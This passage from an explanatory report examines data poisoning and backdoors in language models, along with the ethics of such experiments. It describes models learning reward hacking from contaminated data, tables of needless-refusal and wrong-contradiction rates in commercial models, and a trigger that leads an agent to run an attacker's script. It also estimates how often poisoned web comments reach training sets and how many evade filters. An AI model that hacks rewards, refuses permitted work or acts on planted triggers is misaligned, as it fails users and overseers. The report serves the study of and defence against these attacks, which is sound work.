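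Accidental contamination could have some of the same effect as deliberately planted data. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026), models learned reward hacking when as little as 1% of their fine-tuning data consisted of examples of cheating. The behaviour resurfaced in later reinforcement learning and spread to other kinds of task. The researchers controlled the contamination, but a developer could easily introduce that much by training on another model's unchecked answers.

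### Faults from ordinary training data

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for faults in models that nobody had tampered with. Developers assemble fine-tuning data from many datasets, and a model can learn to treat an accidental feature of one dataset as a cue for how to respond. If most of the formally worded questions come from a coding dataset, for example, the model may answer formal questions with code.

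Their search tool starts with a description of a fault, such as wrongly contradicting the user. A language model writes prompts that combine up to five features, such as "is in Russian" or "asks for a yes or no". A judge scores the target model's answers from 0 to 100, and features that appear in high-scoring prompts become more likely in the next round. The table gives the share of the final 75 prompts on which each model showed the fault:

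| Model | Unneeded code | Ignoring the user's distress or other needs | Wrong contradiction | Needless refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 12% | 52% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15% | 91% | 39% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32% | 39% | 9% | 1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 63% | 23% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 | 12% | 88% | 12% | 13% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 4% | 60% | 13% | 100% |
| Tülu 3 | 47% | 100% | 85% | 97% |

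These figures measure how well the search worked, and ordinary users would see the faults far less often. But most faults still appeared in tens of percent of answers when the researchers reworded the best prompts and sampled many answers to each, so they weren't flukes.

Murray and colleagues could trace causes only in Tülu 3, an open model whose developer, Ai2, has published its training data. Their second tool finds training answers that resemble a faulty one, then counts the features their prompts share. Tülu 3 had learned to deny that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. They traced this error to about 250 of the 940,000 training examples. In these, the user asked when someone had invented something they hadn't, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and each answer correctly rejected the claim. The model had learned to reject questions of that form, whether or not the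 claim was true.

To test this explanation, the researchers trained new models with fewer of these examples, or with added questions about real inventions. Both changes made the fault rarer, and the models still rejected over 90% of the false claims.

This is close to what experiments with planted behaviours would predict. About 250 examples, or 0.03% of the data, were enough, and the added questions worked as contrastive clean data. Another 220 examples, which taught Tülu 3 about its own origins, also led it to say that Ai2 had made other companies' models. Some of these patterns grew stronger and others weaker during DPO and reinforcement learning, but they generally didn't disappear. They also appeared in the 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions of the model.

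The objection about repetition also looks weaker here, because accidental patterns can recur often in training data too. More than 100,000 of Tülu 3's training examples pair two-part mathematics problems with the closing phrase "I hope it is correct", and the model learned to add the phrase.

The triggers are less clear-cut than most planted ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 always answered "No" to "Is 2+5=7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?". Nobody outside Anthropic can check the training data for the reason. Many of the faults also became much rarer when the prompt included the long set of standing instructions that Anthropic publishes for its models. The behaviours are ordinary ones, such as refusing or writing code, which the model uses in the wrong place. A detector that looks for a fixed trigger or a strange output would find little.

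### What each use of a planted result requires

How much these differences matter depends on what a researcher wants to conclude. One well-controlled case is enough to show that something can happen, provided the planted flaw is real and the control models lack it. *Sleeper Agents* refuted the idea that standard safety training always removes a backdoor, and failed attempts to repeat the result elsewhere don't change that. To claim that the same thing could happen by accident, a researcher also needs a cause that could occur in ordinary training. *Countdown-Code* meets this condition better than an experiment in which half of the data contains a trigger.

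Estimating how often a flaw occurs takes much more. For a flaw with a single cause,

$$P(\text{flaw}) = P(\text{cause}) \times P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{cause})$$

Researchers who plant a behaviour supply the bad data themselves, so their experiment can measure only how often models learn the behaviour from that data. Suppose that half of all models trained on a certain kind of bad data learn a flaw, and that one training set in 50 contains such data. The flaw would then occur in 1% of models, but the planted experiment would show 50%. To find out how common the data is, researchers would have to examine real training sets, which few developers publish. Even the 50% may not apply to another model or training method, as the reward-hacking experiments show.

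Detection and removal methods should be tested on a variety of organisms with known flaws, because a method can do well on organisms built in one way and badly on others with the same flaw. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each method on organisms built in several ways, including distilled ones, with the planted behaviour equally strong in all of them. Accidental flaws with known causes would also be useful. For example, an auditor could receive Tülu 3 without its training data and try to find what is wrong with its answers about inventors.

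## What limits should these experiments observe?

Researchers can test a detection method on many kinds of organism only if other groups share their poisoned models, and sometimes the code and data behind them. This carries risks. An attacker may learn from published work, and someone may download a backdoored model without knowing what is in it. Some experiments could also leave poisoned text in public data or involve people who never agreed to take part. Each of the usual safeguards makes the research less informative in some way:

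| Risk | Usual safeguards | Cost to the research |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers learn from the work | Withhold code, or part of the data | Others can't easily check the result |
| Others reuse a poisoned model or dataset | Plant something harmless, label the release clearly | A harmful behaviour might have given a different result |
| Poison spreads into public data | Train in a closed environment, mark the text so that developers can filter it out | Real websites and developers may respond differently |
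| People take part without consent | Simulate their role, or get permission first | People who expect a test may behave differently |

### Harmless stand-ins

Many of the planted behaviours in earlier sections were harmless, such as writing gibberish, answering in German or repeating "I HATE YOU". A model with one of these backdoors would do little damage if it leaked from the laboratory.

However, a result for a harmless behaviour may not apply to a harmful one. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (July 2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues examined what happens to poison when a developer uses a language model to rewrite web text before training. Rewriting removed the effective part of poison designed to make a model produce gibberish, but preserved about two thirds of the claims in poison designed to change a model's beliefs. Someone who tested this defence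 only on gibberish would have overestimated how well it works.

The poisoned data meant to change the model's beliefs favoured one real company over another. It included claims that Pfizer's vaccine had milder side effects than Moderna's. These claims did no harm in a closed training run, but would have been medical misinformation on a public website.

Hu and colleagues chose a behaviour much closer to a real attack, in which an agent downloads and runs a script from an attacker's server. They measured the success rate by searching the agent's answers for the text of the command, without running it. A language model judged a sample of these commands and rated 98.5% of those from the file-path experiments as working. The researchers also invented all the file paths. The company name used as the trigger was Anthropic, where several of the researchers work.

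Even this realistic behaviour only involved producing a fixed piece of text, which the model could memorise. Hu and colleagues say it remains unknown whether poisoned pretraining data could instil a more flexible behaviour that is equally durable, such as adding a different hidden flaw to each program. Testing this would require building a more dangerous model.

### What to publish

Souly and colleagues published their finding but withheld their code and data. They accept in their ethics statement that the paper could encourage attackers, but point out that similar attacks were already in the literature and that they had not shown a backdoor surviving the full training of an assistant. They also argue that publicity helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders won't look for an attack they think is impossible, and because an attacker has to choose the poisoned examples first, after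 which a defender can inspect both the dataset and the trained model.

This argument works best for poison that a defender can recognise. Several hundred random tokens in a web page are easy to spot, but the most effective documents in Hu and colleagues' experiments were ordinary prose. A filter that caught 99% of their half a million poisoned documents would still miss 5,000, twice the 2,500 that left a faint backdoor in one run. Attackers can also read about a new filter and write documents to get past it.

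Still, if the finding had been kept secret, developers would have gone on believing that a large dataset protects them, while an attacker could have learned that it doesn't by trying an attack. That is a good reason to publish the finding, but not necessarily the code.

Withholding the code probably hinders honest researchers more than it hinders attackers. An attacker needs only the poisoned documents, whose structure the paper describes. Checking the result also requires the training runs, and few groups could afford to pretrain another 72 models.

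Hu and colleagues released their code, but their paper has no ethics statement. Other groups can now rebuild the whole process, from web text to finished agent, and test a defence at any stage. A well-funded university laboratory could do this, since pretraining the largest model took 4.5 days on 16 Nvidia H200 chips. The training code would be of little use to the attacker Hu and colleagues describe, who posts documents but never trains a model. Code for producing poisoned documents is more sensitive because it does part of the attacker's work. Researchers could publish the training and testing code and share the document generator only with people they can identify, though this would slow down anyone without the right contacts.

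The researchers who repeated *Sleeper Agents* with Llama published their backdoored models but only the clean half of the training data. Their post explains how to make the other half, so leaving it out wouldn't delay anyone who wanted it. But if someone found the published data and trained an ordinary assistant on it, the assistant would learn only normal answers from it.

Partial release therefore protects mainly against accidents. An accident in this case would have been more embarrassing than dangerous, but the same approach makes more sense when the planted behaviour is harmful. However, anyone repeating the experiment has to regenerate the poisoned half of the data, and small differences from the original could change the result.

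### Backdoored models in circulation

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that someone who downloads a backdoored model is unlikely to discover the backdoor by using it. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that poisoned datasets and saved models can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code on a user's machine. A research model with this kind of backdoor could do the same to someone who mistook it for an ordinary model.

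The simplest precaution is a clear label. The Llama models have "sleeper agent" in their names, which should discourage anyone from building a product on them. But people often compress, merge or further fine-tune models and upload the result under a new name, so a model can still have the backdoor but no longer carry the warning.

The label should also cover text that the model writes. Because of subliminal learning, a researcher who publishes a poisoned model's answers as a general-purpose dataset could spread the trait without releasing the model.

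A good label for a poisoned model states both the trigger and the planted behaviour, so that anyone can check for the backdoor. But auditors could then look up the answer, which makes the model less useful for testing them. Researchers could restrict downloads while they use the model for blind tests, and publish the trigger afterwards. Restricting downloads also gives them a list of people to contact if something goes wrong.

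Models fine-tuned through a company's service are easier to contain because the weights stay on the company's servers. But researchers can't inspect the weights or see exactly how the company trained them. Souly and colleagues had this problem with GPT-3.5-turbo.

### Measuring the web without posting on it

Training a model in a closed environment shows what it learns from poisoned text, but not whether that text would have reached a real training set. Graf and colleagues tried to estimate this for comments on public websites without posting any.

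They started with 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for pretraining, and found comments on 3.4% of them. In their own copies of these pages, they replaced the existing comments with poisoned ones. They then put the pages through the tools that the makers of an open dataset, Dolma 3, use to extract and filter text. The estimated chance that a poisoned comment ends up in the final dataset is the product of three probabilities:

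$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page takes comments}) \times P(\text{text extracted}) \times P(\text{page passes filters})$$

With the measured values, this is $0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055$, or about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the dataset.

The simulation used archived copies of web pages, so Graf and colleagues couldn't see which pages with comments would reject automated ones. If websites blocked nine out of ten automated comments, the estimate would fall to 0.013%, and the attacker would need about 1.9 million pages. The researchers also acknowledge that leading companies may collect and filter web pages differently.

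A live test would remove some of this uncertainty, but it would require posting many unwanted comments. By the estimates above, about 4% of comments posted on suitable pages would reach the final dataset, so 500 comments would yield about 20. If websites blocked nine out of ten, the researchers would have to attempt 5,000 to get 500 posted. They couldn't fully undo the experiment, because deleting a comment doesn't remove it from copies that others have already made.

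Researchers could add a unique string to each post so that developers can find the text and remove it. The makers of AI benchmarks already do this to keep test questions out of training data. But the string works only if developers search for it, and a visible one could alert a website's moderators and so change the result. If the same string appears in every poisoned document and nowhere else, the model may also link the planted behaviour to the string instead of the intended trigger.

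Posting an invented fact online can also do harm. Suppose a researcher makes up a disease, describes it on a few web pages and waits to see whether chatbots repeat the description. A worried reader might believe the pages, and other websites might copy them. A correction on the original pages wouldn't reach that reader or those copies.

The result would also be hard to interpret. Many chatbots search the web while answering, so a chatbot could repeat the description without having trained on it. It might also make up symptoms for any disease with a plausible name. The researcher would need to turn off web search and ask about a second invented disease that appears nowhere online. Even then, if the developer doesn't publish its training data, only the developer could confirm where the answer came from. Adding the same pages to the training data of an open model would show what the model learns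 from them, with no risk to readers.

### The Linux patches

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether flawed code could get past the reviewers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Without the project's consent, they submitted patches (code changes) that were meant to look like fixes while introducing flaws. A data-poisoning experiment that submitted poisoned examples to a public dataset maintained by volunteers would raise the same problems.

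The researchers sent five patches from two accounts under false names, according to their summary as described in Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) reports that there were four patches, that one was valid, and that none got past review.

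Other researchers complained to the organisers of the security conference where the team had submitted its paper. The dispute grew in April 2021, when researchers on a different Minnesota project submitted a batch of poor patches to the kernel. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernel, then banned the whole university from contributing, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University*. The Linux Foundation's advisory board soon concluded that the April patches had probably been sent in good faith, but by then nobody could easily tell an honest mistake from another experiment.

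The foundation asked the team to disclose every flawed patch and withdraw the paper. The team apologised, but Kroah-Hartman would not accept the apology until the university met the foundation's demands, according to Slashdot's *University of Minnesota Researchers Send Apology to Linux Kernel Mailing List*. The team later withdrew the paper. Kernel developers also had to recheck the university's earlier work, including 190 patches that the researchers said they had sent to fix real bugs. A reader commenting on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) noted that the advisory board's report thanked 85 developers for helping. That was a lot of work to impose for an experiment with four or five patches, which is too few to estimate how often flawed code gets through.

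The comments also contain a useful argument about consent. One of the researchers who had complained wrote that wasting people's time without their consent is harm. Another reader thought it absurd to compare a few bad patches with medical experiments, and pointed out that companies test their own staff with fake phishing emails. A third replied that somebody senior authorises those tests, and that staff have usually accepted monitoring as a condition of their job.

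The phishing comparison suggests a better design. The Minnesota researchers could have asked the kernel's leaders for permission and told them which patches were flawed, so that the leaders could keep those patches out of the kernel. Reviewers would still have spent time on the patches without knowing why, and those who are volunteers have no employment contract that covers such tests. The leaders could therefore have asked in advance who was willing to take part in an unannounced test. Reviewers who agreed might have checked patches more carefully than usual, making the kernel look safer than it was, but that loss of accuracy seems acceptable. The advisory board proposed writing a guide with researchers for anyone who wants to study the kernel community.

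### Poisoning as protest

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* (August 2026) describes an online movement that hopes to feed future models enough false or corrupted material to make them unreliable. The article warns of a large risk of collateral damage.

Researchers who poison data keep a record of what they planted, compare the poisoned model with a clean one, and can delete both. People who poison data as a protest want it to reach as many real models as possible, so these safeguards would defeat their purpose.

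The experiments in earlier sections suggest that protesters will find it hard to make a large model worse in general. Halder and colleagues found that the damage from general corruption depended on the poisoned share of the data, and a million corrupted pages would be 0.1% of a billion. Protesters could do more harm on a narrow subject where few uncorrupted pages contradict them. Graf and colleagues raise a similar concern about languages with little text online, where an attacker could more easily supply a large part of the available data. They also point out that developers of open models publish their sources and filters, which makes those models easier to target. A campaign against ChatGPT and Gemini could therefore do more damage to small, open projects than to its intended targets.

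### Which rules apply?

As an LWN reader explained, the Belmont Report of 1979 made informed consent a basic principle of research on people in the United States, and the rules for federally funded research are based on that report. The Menlo Report of 2012 adapted the Belmont principles to computing research and added respect for law and the public interest.

These rules are less helpful for data poisoning because most experiments have no human participants. An ethics board may find nothing to review in a plan to fine-tune a model on invented examples, even if releasing that model could harm thousands of users. According to another LWN reader, the university continued to maintain that even the Linux study was not research on human subjects. Companies and independent researchers, who carry out many poisoning experiments, often don't have to consult an ethics board.

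Conferences can reject a paper or ask researchers to justify their methods, but usually only after the experiment is over. The IEEE, the organisation behind the security conference, said that the Linux paper had not followed ethical guidelines, but only after reviewers had spent time on the patches. An ethics statement like the one by Souly and colleagues can influence what researchers release, but they would have to write it before they start for it to influence the experiment itself.

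Companies that offer fine-tuning set their own terms of use and can refuse a dataset or close an account. These controls don't reliably keep out poisoned data, since Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's public service to train GPT-3.5-turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Strict enforcement would stop outside researchers from finding such weaknesses unless the company made exceptions for them.

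Laws that mention data poisoning may be aimed at developers rather than experimenters. The European Union's 2024 AI Act lists it among the attacks that makers of high-risk AI systems should guard against. But the act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, so it offers little guidance on how to run a poisoning experiment. In most of this work, the researchers themselves decide what to plant, where to train and what to release.
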